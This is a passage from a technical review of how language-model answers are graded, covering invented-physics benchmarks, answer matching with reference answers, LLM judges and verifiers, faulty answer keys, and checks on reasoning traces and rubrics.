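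2. Formulation. It rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. Prediction. It applies the rules to five new situations.
4. Review. It looks back at its three earlier answers and says which of them, if any, contains an error.

Every stage runs in a new session that receives only the text of earlier answers, not the hidden reasoning behind them. This lets Zhang see where a model goes wrong, although a mistake in the rules can still carry over into the predictions.

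For each world, Zhang wrote a list of conditions that correct rules must meet. In the F = mv world, for example, the rules must state that a heavier body moves more slowly under the same push. A set of rules fails automatically if it contains certain errors, such as a rule that bodies coast after a push ends. The first two worlds also have a test of organisation, which a set of rules fails if it is too long, repeats itself, adds mechanisms that no observation supports, or lists many rules without connecting them.

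Zhang locked the prompts, criteria and expected answers before collecting any results. Each file has a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character, so later edits would be visible. This matters because a researcher can easily loosen a criterion written in ordinary language after seeing an inconvenient result. However, locking the criteria doesn't ensure that they are correct.

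Two judges, one Claude model and one GPT model, graded every answer separately. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a world, as they did in all three, a person settled all the disputed cases. A trial counted as a pass only if the model being tested passed the first three stages, including every prediction, and the test of organisation where it applied.

| Model | F = mv | Aristotelian | Decay World |
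|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Five trials per model and world are too few to rank the models, as Zhang acknowledges. The totals also combine different criteria, because the F = mv trials included a test of organisation and Decay World did not. GPT-5.5 passed the first three stages in all five F = mv trials but failed three of those trials on organisation alone. Without that test, the totals would be 9, 6 and 0.

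In the F = mv world, Claude failed because it rewrote rules it had first stated correctly, while Gemini usually failed at induction. In the Aristotelian world, modern ideas appeared in other words. For instance, Claude avoided "density" but wrote "heavier per equal volume".

The self-reviews usually missed errors. When the first three stages contained an error, models reported none in 5 of 6 trials for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotelian mechanics and 10 of 15 for Decay World. But the reviewing session received only the model's earlier answers, not the original observations, so contradictions between answers were easier to notice than contradictions between a rule and the observations.

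Scoring only the predictions would have made the model look better. It got every prediction right in 24 of the 45 trials, but in 9 of those 24 it had failed induction or formulation.

### Right direction, wrong ratio

Four of the five situations in Decay World ask for a number, which gives 60 predictions over 15 trials. Of these, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. According to Zhang, models most often went wrong by assuming that energy falls by 1% a second and working out the measured quantity from that. A flywheel's energy depends on the square of its speed, so its speed would then fall by only about 0.5% a second. After 100 seconds, a wheel that started at 200 radians per second would still turn at 121, whereas the answer key gives 73.

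Zhang concludes that models grasp direction well and quantity poorly, but only the claim about quantity has good evidence. The observations describe one decline after another, and the correct direction is down in all four situations, so a model that always answered "it decreases" would get 60 out of 60.

The numerical questions about the F = mv world have a similar problem, because the altered law and the ordinary law usually give the same direction.

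| Situation | Ordinary physics | F = mv | Does the direction tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block from rest for twice as long | Four times the distance | Twice the distance | No |
| Dropping a stone from twice the height | 1.4 times as long to fall | Twice as long | No |
| Throwing a ball forward off a cliff | Lands some way out | Lands at the foot of the cliff | Yes |

A question about direction is useful in an altered world only if its answer differs under the real and altered laws. Question writers can check this in advance by answering each question under both laws and keeping only those with different answers.

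Some of the wrong ratios may also be due to errors in the key. One question asks for the radius of a marble's orbit after 60 seconds, starting from one metre. According to the observations, such orbits slowly shrink, but no rate is given. Zhang's key applies the 1% loss to the radius and gives 0.55 metres. But the observations also include a sliding ball that steadily loses speed. If the marble is slowed by 1% a second in the same way, and gravity works as usual, its angular momentum falls by 1% a second. The radius is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so it falls by about 2% a second and ends at 0.30 metres.

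A model that reasoned this way would count as getting the ratio wrong. The two readings can't both hold, because smaller orbits are faster under ordinary gravity. Zhang's results combine all four situations, so they don't show how much this question contributed. The direction is the same under both readings, so here too a qualitative key is safer than a numerical one.

### Two mechanisms that predict the same observations

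Zhang's criteria for the F = mv world automatically fail any explanation that involves resistance. Yet ordinary mechanics with a strong enough resistance predicts everything on the list of observations. Suppose that force equals mass times acceleration, as usual, but that every moving body meets a resistance $cmv$, proportional to its mass $m$ and speed $v$. Under a steady push $F$ from rest,

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = F - cmv, \qquad v(t) = \frac{F}{cm}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right)$$

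If $c$ is 1,000 per second, the body reaches 99% of its final speed in under 5 milliseconds, which looks instantaneous. The final speed is proportional to the push and inversely proportional to the mass, as in the F = mv world. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same steady speed, and a body stops almost at once when the push ends. This resistance would have to act everywhere, since bodies behave the same way in empty space.

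Zhang could reply that nothing in the observations points to such a resistance, and that the prompt asks for as few rules as possible. Those are reasons to prefer the simpler theory, but they don't justify marking the other one as wrong about the world, because no observation on the list could show that it is. A builder who wants the simplest theory can score simplicity separately.

This may have affected the results. Zhang reports that Gemini fell back on ordinary mechanics in four of its five F = mv trials, but in three of those four it made every prediction correctly. A model that simply used ordinary mechanics would have wrongly predicted four times the distance for the longer push. Either an equivalent mechanism or a banned word in an otherwise correct set of rules could explain this mismatch.

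The Aristotelian answer key has a related fault, which is that the observations allow one of its answers but don't require it. The question describes a feather released in a chamber with no air. The expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist, because Aristotle rejected the vacuum. None of the 12 observations mentions empty space, but they show that a pebble falls more slowly through honey than through air, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the feather would fall freely. Claude predicted that it would fall straight down and was marked wrong.

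Stated generally, let $E$ be the set of experiments that a model is allowed to perform, and let $M(e)$ be the result that mechanism $M$ predicts for experiment $e$. If $M^*$ is the true mechanism, a verifier should accept $M$ when

$$M(e) = M^*(e) \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

If two mechanisms predict the same result for every allowed experiment, the model cannot determine which is true, and a verifier that accepts only one of them scores the model on luck or taste.

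Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote this principle into their judge's instructions in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their system, LongChang, places a model in a simulated room of balls and boxes where one law may differ from ordinary physics. In one scene, balls bounce differently on tiles of different colours. The instructions don't require the model to prove that colour is the cause, since a hidden difference in material would look the same.

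A mechanism can fit the experiments the model ran and still be wrong. In another LongChang scene, when a red ball and a blue ball collide, the red one turns blue and the blue one turns red. Two obvious explanations are that the balls swap colours or that each ball flips to the other colour.

| Balls that collide | Result if they swap | Result if each flips |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Blue and red | Blue and red |
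| Red and red | Red and red | Blue and blue |

Whether the balls swap colors or each ball flips its color, a red–blue collision looks the same, so repeating it can't distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which rules out flipping. A verifier should reject "each ball flips" even from a model that never ran this test, because the model could have run it.

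### Finding a hidden law

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out altered laws by running their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In some worlds, a force weakens with distance in an unusual way or periodically reverses. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. A model chooses where to place test particles, receives slightly noisy measurements of their motion, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

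The program and the explanation get separate grades. The program has to predict new trajectories with an error below 10% of the natural variation in the motion. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts, and the explanation needs at least 90% of the marks. The best of the 11 models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. The model with the smallest prediction error did not have the best explanations.

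Wiemann and colleagues tell models that the laws may be unfamiliar and ask them to find those laws. Yang and colleagues say only "Explore freely and report what you learn," so a model has to notice something odd and decide to investigate it. Its report counts as a full discovery only if it states the altered law correctly and supports every claim with experiments.

GPT-6-Astra made full discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs in altered worlds (16.7%). The other 11 models made none. Telling GPT-6-Astra to look for unusual laws and giving it a clue raised its rate to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. Its main weakness was reporting incomplete laws. For example, one report showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance.

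Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge found that none of its reports supported all their claims. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and the two models with the highest scores for evidence also came from OpenAI, so the judge may have been biased toward them. They may instead have written more careful reports, but no person checked the judge's decisions.

One LongChang scene has no altered law, and the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports about it. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, reported that a decorative grey tile had less friction, after pushing a ball that was already moving. Any benchmark of altered laws needs an unaltered scene like this one, because otherwise it doesn't penalize a model that reports anomalies everywhere.

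### Why a judge comes back

Even when a program can compare predicted motion with simulated motion, the explanation is useful as evidence about untested cases. This is true even if mechanisms that always predict the same results are equally acceptable. A verifier can run only a finite number of experiments, and Wiemann and colleagues allow a margin of error in each. They also let models fit up to five adjustable numbers to the data. A formula could therefore fit the tested trajectories without including the invisible particle that causes them, and then fail in other cases.

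Grading an explanation takes a person or a language model, and equivalent mechanisms can look very different. For example, a grader has to solve an equation to see that strong resistance reproduces the F = mv world, and that is much harder than recognising a paraphrase. Even though the builder of an invented world knows its laws exactly, the grader can still misjudge an explanation.

Zhang's human audit shows how unpredictable this can be. Whenever the two judges disagreed about the content of an answer, a person decided which judge was right. These figures come from the first audited round in each world. In the first two worlds, that round took place before the trials that produced the pass rates.

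| World | Disputed cases | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Someone who tested the judges only on Aristotelian mechanics would have chosen the GPT judge, which was wrong in most of the disputed F = mv cases. The audit covered only cases where the judges disagreed, so any mistake they both made is still in the results.

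In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes cited a banned word that did not appear in the answer, or objected to a word that was not on the banned list. Zhang found one of these faults in 16 of the judge's 18 disputed verdicts. Six of the 18 verdicts were right, so at least 4 of those 6 were right for a bad reason. A text search would have found the banned words without these errors, and the judge could then have dealt only with the meaning of the rules.

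A builder can also replace part of the explanation with questions that have fixed answers. For example, "Two red balls collide. Does either change colour?" tests whether colliding balls swap colours or flip them, and the builder can get the answer by running the simulator. Such questions can only distinguish between mechanisms that the builder thought of in advance.

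## Comparing a free answer with a reference answer

A program can grade a fixed label by checking whether it matches the reference label. When a model answers in its own words, a person, program or model has to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Five common methods for this range from rigid rules to language models, and the rigid ones fail more often but more predictably.

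### Five methods on one question

Tanks A, B and C have identical drains at the bottom and hold water 3, 2 and 1 metres deep. The task is to rank the tanks by how fast the water leaves them. Deeper water leaves faster, so the reference answer is "A > B > C". Suppose three models give the replies at the top of this table.

| Method | "C < B < A" | "A drains fastest and C slowest" | "From slowest to fastest: A, B, C" |
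|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Exact match | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Symbolic equivalence | Accept | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |
| Answer matching, or a trained verifier | Accept | Accept, if it infers where B belongs | Reject, if it notices the reversed order |
| Hybrid | Accept by rule | Model decides | Model decides |

Exact match accepts only a reply that is identical to the reference answer, so it rejects both correct replies. Loosening it can make it worse: a version that compares only the tanks' letters, in the order they appear, would still reject both and would also accept the backwards reply.

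A symbolic check converts both answers into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal. It can match "C < B < A" to a reference answer of "A > B > C", or 1/2 to 0.5, but it can't compare answers written as sentences. Math-Verify is a widely used open-source program for this.

In answer matching, a language model reads the question, the reference and the reply, and decides only whether the reply matches the reference. Chandak and colleagues instruct the model to require that a reply contain at least as much information as the reference. The second reply never mentions B, so a model that takes this rule literally might reject it.

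A trained verifier does the same job after extra training on labelled comparisons. Some, such as the xVerify models, return only a verdict. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reason briefly before giving a verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% and 93.0% on two benchmarks made by other groups. OpenAI's GPT-5, which is far more expensive to run, scored 90.4% and 91.8%.

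A hybrid verifier accepts any answer that passes its rules and sends the rest to a model for a second check. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, built one for textbook physics, where a rule may reject a correct answer because it is in different units, such as 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m instead of 600 nm.

| Method | Verdicts correct | Time for about 2,000 answers |
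|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 38.6% | 1 min 46 s |
| Rules, then GPT-4o | 58.6% | 20 min 25 s |
| Rules, then xVerify | 83.3% | 4 min 28 s |
| Rules, then xVerify with extra physics training | 95.9% | 4 min 37 s |

The test somewhat favours the last method because its training data came from the same process as the test data. GPT-4o wrote several equivalent forms of each answer, and people checked them.

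This kind of hybrid also gives wrong answers a second chance to pass. Suppose the rules accept 40% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while the model accepts 95% and 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the hybrid accepts 97% of correct answers and about 6% of wrong ones. A designer who worries more about false acceptances could let the rules reject some answers outright, such as a bare "no" when the reference is "yes".

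### Agreement with the truth

Simple agreement is a poor measure of a grader. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

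Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $p$ is the share of answers that are truly correct, and $q$ is the share that the grader accepts. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that accepts everything has $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, so $P_e$ is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

A July 2025 study compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers are numbers and formulas, so the study used Math-Verify's verdicts as the ground truth.

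| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) as a matcher, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) as a matcher, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Showing the model one option at a time and asking if it is correct | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Taking the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

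The two DeepSeek results are the fairest comparison because only the reference differs between them. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. This is unsurprising, since a model can learn a lot from the options alone.

An overall score can look right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked about one option at a time, its measured accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the method's π was only 0.43, and the two methods often gave the model credit for different questions.

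MATH is of little use for testing how well graders handle answers in words, so two of the researchers also graded replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. Four models supplied 800 replies to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA-Diamond. The comparison used only the 493 and 126 questions left after filtering for clear questions with one answer. On these, even Qwen3-4B, used as a matcher, agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger matchers were within the range of human disagreement. Judges without the reference answer agreed less well with the human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less.

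This is good evidence that current models can recognise a paraphrase. But the human graders also worked from the reference answers, so the study can't show whether those answers were right. The researchers also removed questions with several correct answers, so the results don't cover them.

The ranking of models also changed when they answered freely instead of choosing from options. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models dropped. The choice of matcher had little effect on the ranking. With most matchers, testing free answers cost less than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they see options.

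### Judging with and without the reference

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested whether evidence can substitute for a reference answer. Their questions were about perovskites, a family of crystals used in experimental solar cells. They used a database of 45,441 devices to compute the answers to 755 questions. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, then answered every question in prose. Most searched the literature first, one could also query the database, and one relied only on the model's memory. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

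Three judges graded each answer under three conditions: with the reference and its tolerance, with the material the system had retrieved, and with neither. The table gives results for two of them. The last column is Cohen's κ, which resembles Scott's π but estimates chance agreement slightly differently.

| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
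| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

Wrong answers were so common here that, even with a false acceptance rate of 11%, the figures imply that about 38% of the answers Opus accepted without the reference were wrong. With the reference, the share was under 1%.

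The retrieved material barely helped Opus because many questions asked for a median, a count or a trend across hundreds of papers, and the judge saw at most eight passages. The questions closest to qualitative ones asked about comparisons between materials and trends over time. Opus did no better than chance on these without the reference (κ of 0.09 or less), but with it, κ was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends. These questions required a rough size as well as a direction, so the gap might be smaller for questions that ask only for a direction.

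Without help, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, compared with 6% to 11% of those from systems that retrieved text. Seeing the queries and their results let it catch some errors, such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

Weaker judges also got the ranking wrong. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-14B gave the top rank to the system that relied on memory, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct.

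Grading by Opus with the retrieved material gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, even though Opus rejected a third of the correct answers. It accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones, so validating the judge by comparing overall scores would have missed these errors.

Qwen3-14B made many grading errors even with the reference, although a much smaller model of the same family had graded MATH answers almost perfectly. The grading rules probably explain much of the gap. A MATH answer is one expression, while an answer about solar cells could be a list of papers or a number with its own tolerance and citation. So a matcher's score on short mathematical answers is weak evidence of how well it will grade other kinds of answers.

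Because the reference defined the truth in this experiment, the near-perfect result for Opus doesn't show whether the reference answers were right, only that Opus could apply them. Han and colleagues found 13 suspicious records in the database, more than half of them from papers on cells for indoor light, where efficiency figures aren't comparable with those for sunlight. Six of the 755 reference answers depended on these records, and dropping those questions hardly changed the results.

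### Which answers cause errors

Two unrelated benchmarks for verifiers are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorts answers by type. It contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. The verifier receives the reference answer. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for some of the answer types.

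| Type of answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One option from a list | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Several options from a list | 94.1% | 98.2% |
| Several numbers | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| Algebraic formula | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| Equation | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Specific words | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Words that need a comparison of meaning | 85.3% | 90.4% |

Models often rejected a correct list because its items came in a different order, or a correct formula because it wasn't simplified. The last row is closest to qualitative answers, and even Qwen3-32B got nearly one in ten of those verdicts wrong. Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions.

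They also built VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best score at the time was 72.6%, only slightly above the 70.9% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything, since 709 of the responses are wrong. Zheng, Huang and colleagues later reported 90.4% for GPT-5. They also found that scores on these responses depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. One version of Qwen3-30B scored 88.7% with their wording and 75.4% with another.

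*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports that exact match, a rule-based check, scored 50.6% on VerifyBench and 70.8% on VerifyBench-Hard, almost the same as rejecting every answer. For Math-Verify, another rule-based verifier, the paper reports 67.0% on VerifyBench, while Yan and colleagues report 45.9% overall and 8.6% on answers in words. Half of the answers in words are wrong, so Math-Verify would have scored about 50% on them by rejecting every answer it couldn't read. Yan and colleagues probably counted unreadable answers as verifier errors. Researchers who report a verifier's accuracy should state how they scored such answers.

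The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Its results show a trade-off between strict and lenient verifiers. When each verifier read the whole response and returned a short verdict, the trained xVerify-8B was 90.0% accurate and the general model Qwen2.5-7B was 83.5% accurate. But xVerify accepted only 85% of the correct answers, while Qwen accepted 94%. About 45% of the responses are correct, so these figures imply that xVerify accepted roughly 6% of the wrong answers and Qwen 25%.

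xVerify was strictest in mathematics, where it accepted only 56% of the correct answers, compared with 97% in chemistry. Chemistry has many synonyms, such as sodium chloride and NaCl, but a model can learn many of them as pairs. A correct mathematical answer can be written in endless ways, and recognising that two forms are equivalent takes some algebra.

Physics looked fairly easy in this benchmark, where xVerify-8B judged 92.7% of responses correctly. But it was the hardest of the five areas of science in *SCI-VerifyBench*, a benchmark for verifiers by Zheng, Huang and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter xVerify model scored 55.6% on physics there, and GPT-5 scored 74.6%.

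The difference probably comes more from how the researchers chose the answers than from physics. They preferred answers that models disagreed on, and 30% of the items are reference answers that models had rewritten in another form, for example by factoring a formula or expanding it as a series. GPT-5 judged fewer than half of these rewritten answers correctly in physics and mathematics. A question writer can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying the form of the answer or asking only for a direction.

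### Rules that nobody wrote down

Two graders can agree on what an answer means and still disagree about whether to accept it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an answer of 1 + 3.14 when the reference is 1 + π. The answer is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an engineering problem that expects a rounded value.

Numerical tolerances vary just as much. Chandak and colleagues told matchers to allow an error of 1%. Han and colleagues allowed 1% for a value from a single paper, 5% for a median, and 25% for the size of a difference or trend. A median that is 3% off would therefore pass under Han and colleagues' rules but fail under Chandak and colleagues' rules. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues treat two formulas as equivalent although one has a coefficient of 4.557 where the other works out to 4.551, which is reasonable but also assumes a tolerance.

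The rule for how complete an answer must be is also unwritten. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is "6.79Nm" and the model writes "6.79". People marked this correct, presumably because the question already gives the unit. In another example, about corn genetics, the reference is "AaCCRr" and the answer is "AaCCrr". Many matching programs ignore capitalization, but in genetics it distinguishes one gene variant from another, so the answer is wrong.

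AutoVerifier tries to find such rules from a verifier's mistakes. It runs the verifier on 5,000 labelled answers and groups the verdicts that contradict the labels. A language model then proposes a rule for each group, with examples and counterexamples. If the rule is precise enough, it becomes a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The system adopts the program only if it makes no new errors on the 5,000 answers. Rules that need judgement go into the instructions for GPT-5.4-Mini, which decides every case the programs abstain on.

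On four benchmarks, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0% with the benchmarks' own instructions, 91.3% with the improved instructions, and 93.1% with both the improved instructions and the programs. The programs decided 32% of the cases and never contradicted a benchmark's label.

These rules come from people's labels, so they reflect the labellers' habits as well as the truth. A verifier may score higher partly because it has learned conventions that another group of graders would reject. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 80 of the remaining disagreements, they attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier. At this level of accuracy, the labels limit what the benchmarks can measure.

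Stating the rules in the question would be fairer. The torque question could say "answer in newton metres, to within 1%; you may omit the unit". The tank question could say "list all three letters, fastest first", which would have prevented the backwards reply, or at least made it clearly wrong.

### When one reference answer is not enough

Chandak and colleagues recommend listing every distinct correct answer if a question has more than one. But some questions have too many correct answers to list, such as "Give flow rates for which the tank's level falls." For that question, a program should ignore the reference answer and check whether the outflow exceeds the inflow.

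Their matching instructions also allow a reply to add "additional possible correct answers" to the reference. This is sensible for open questions but risky for questions about direction. If the reference is "rises", the reply "it could rise, fall or stay the same" includes the reference and might pass. The researchers did not test whether a matcher wrongly accepts vague or multiple answers. For questions about direction, the instructions should require the matcher to reject any reply that doesn't commit to one label, unless the reference is itself a set of outcomes.

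Replies can also be more or less detailed than the reference. In the same instructions, "Labrador" matches "dog" because it is more specific. The matcher doesn't check whether the animal was a Labrador, since it only compares the reply with the reference. Similarly, if the tank's drain is closed and the reference is "rises", the reply "rises at a steady speed" can pass even if the tank widens towards the top and the rise slows down.

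A reply with too little detail may deserve a separate grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, grades replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A partial grade is also useful for qualitative answers. For example, "it may rise" could earn one when the full answer is that the level may rise, fall or stay constant.

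Those four grades would work poorly for a question whose correct answer is "undetermined". Jackson and colleagues use "not attempted" both for replies that admit ignorance and for those that say more context is needed. That suits their benchmark, where every question has a definite answer. But for the tank with both valves open, "I'd need to know the two flow rates" is correct, and a grader following these rules would mark it "not attempted". The reference should therefore include the reason, as in "undetermined, because nobody has said which flow is larger". A matcher can then accept replies that identify the missing fact and put "I don't know" in another category.

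The perovskite judges faced a similar problem when a system replied that no device met the conditions. The reply alone didn't show whether this was a correct finding or a failed search.

Sometimes a correct reply and the reference use different definitions. One MMLU-Pro question asks for "the total change in entropy" when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference is zero, but Gemma 3, an open model from Google, answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. Both are physically right, because the gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, making their combined change zero. Textbooks often include the surroundings in the "total", which supports the reference, but the question mentions only the gas.

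Making this a qualitative question wouldn't settle the dispute, because "it increases" is right for the gas and "it stays the same" is right for the total. The writer has to name the system in the question, for example "the entropy of the gas and its surroundings together".

### When the reference is wrong

Wrong references do more harm as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose 4 of every 100 references are wrong, and no answer matches a wrong reference by accident. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 42 of its answers to 100 questions are marked wrong, and only 2 or 3 of those are correct. If a model is right 98% of the time, about 6 are marked wrong, and 4 of those are correct.

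The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues fits this pattern, since faulty questions and reference answers caused most of the apparent errors. These faults distort scores most on small benchmarks. With 50 problems, each wrong reference lowers the score of a model that answers correctly by two percentage points.

A strong model's "errors" are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in a key, but that doesn't justify accepting whatever the model answered. A builder can settle disputed items in four steps:

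1. Collect the alternative answers. Take the replies of several models, and of people if possible, and group those that mean the same thing. An item is worth checking if strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, or if someone makes a specific argument against it.
2. Have someone recheck the reference blind. A person who didn't write the question should first solve it without seeing any answers. They should then compare the candidates in random order, without knowing which one is the reference or which model gave which answer. For a question about direction, a qualitative model or a simulator can provide another check.
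3. Correct the key. If the reference is wrong, replace it. If two answers are right, accept both, or rewrite the question so that only one remains. If nobody can settle the matter, drop the item.
4. Rescore every model, including those whose answers matched the old key, and publish the new scores with a version number. If a correction changes the question itself, all the models have to answer it again.

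For the tank with both valves open, where the reference answer is "rises", the first step would find the answer "it depends on the flows". A blind reviewer would probably give the same answer, and the builder would change the reference. Models that had answered "rises" would then lose credit, but only if the builder rescored every model and not just the one that prompted the complaint.

This procedure is still biased because it starts from disagreements. If every model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, nobody will dispute the item. The builder should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of undisputed items, mixed in with the disputed ones so that reviewers can't tell them apart. The error rate in that sample gives an estimate of how many wrong references remain.

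## Grading explanations and reasoning steps

A check on only the final answer gives full credit to a right answer with a wrong reason. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may reach a right answer by memorising it, relying on an irrelevant pattern, or making errors that cancel out.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates whether the answer is right from whether the reasoning is valid, which gives four combinations. Here they are for a tank with the tap open and the drain closed:

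| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | "Water comes in and none goes out, so the level rises." | "Water comes in and none goes out, so the tank gets fuller. Answer: falls." |
| Invalid reasoning | "Closing the drain makes the tap run faster, so the level rises." | "Closing the drain stops all the flow, so the level stays the same." |

Catching the response at the bottom left requires a check on the reasoning itself.

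### Checking a trace part by part

Bourigault's method makes this easier by having models write the trace in fixed parts. For the tank, a trace would look like this:

| Part | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The tap is open and the drain is closed | Objects, positions, forces and quantities match the picture and the stored facts |
| Change | Water enters and none leaves, so the depth grows | The change obeys physical law and leads to the stated result |
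| Result | The water is deeper | The result matches the predicted change |
| Answer | The level rises | The answer matches the key and doesn't contradict the trace |

Each check returns valid, invalid or abstain. The verifier also labels the type of error, such as reversing a force or confusing before and after. Bourigault built 200 synthetic problems from 17 areas of physics, including pulleys, circuits and fluids, and converted 194 more from existing benchmarks.

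The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was lowest for the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 (18%) and GPT-5.5 (24%). It was between 31% and 35% for four mid-tier models and highest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model (42%). Across all the invalid traces, the most common faults were a wrong change (28%) and a wrong initial state (22%).

To test the verifier, two people with a background in introductory physics labelled 400 traces without seeing its verdicts. They agreed fairly well (κ of 0.72). About 84% of the faults the verifier reported were real by their judgement, and it caught 78% of the faults they found. It was best at spotting answers that contradicted their own trace and worst at spotting errors in units.

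However, the verifier's fixed rules are shallow. They compare directions by looking for words such as "right" and "increases" on one list and "left" and "decreases" on another, so "the leftward force increases" matches both lists. When Bourigault planted errors in correct traces, the rules caught 45% of errors of familiar types and 17% of errors of types held back for testing. A combined version adds a language model as a judge. On the same responses from four models, the rules alone flagged 120 errors and the combined version flagged 813, so most of the flagged errors came from the judge.

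The percentages also depend heavily on how the verifier is set up. In a separate breakdown, the four commercial models answered 79.1% of the synthetic problems correctly, but the combined verifier passed only 36.3% of their traces. So at least 54% of the correct answers lacked a valid trace, compared with 18% to 35% for the same models in the main results. Bourigault's study is good evidence that correct answers often come with bad physics, but it doesn't provide a precise rate.

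### Building a rubric

Most explanations are free text without fixed parts. The usual way to grade them is with a rubric. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $v_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, advise that each criterion should test a single thing and make sense without the question or the other criteria, because their grader is given only the response and one criterion. They weight critical criteria at 5, major ones at 3 and minor ones at 1.

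They also suggest two tests for a proposed criterion. If an answer could meet the criterion and still be wrong about the main question, the criterion's author should give it the lowest weight or leave it out. If a correct answer could fail the criterion by taking another valid route, the criterion's author should reword it, lower its weight or drop it.

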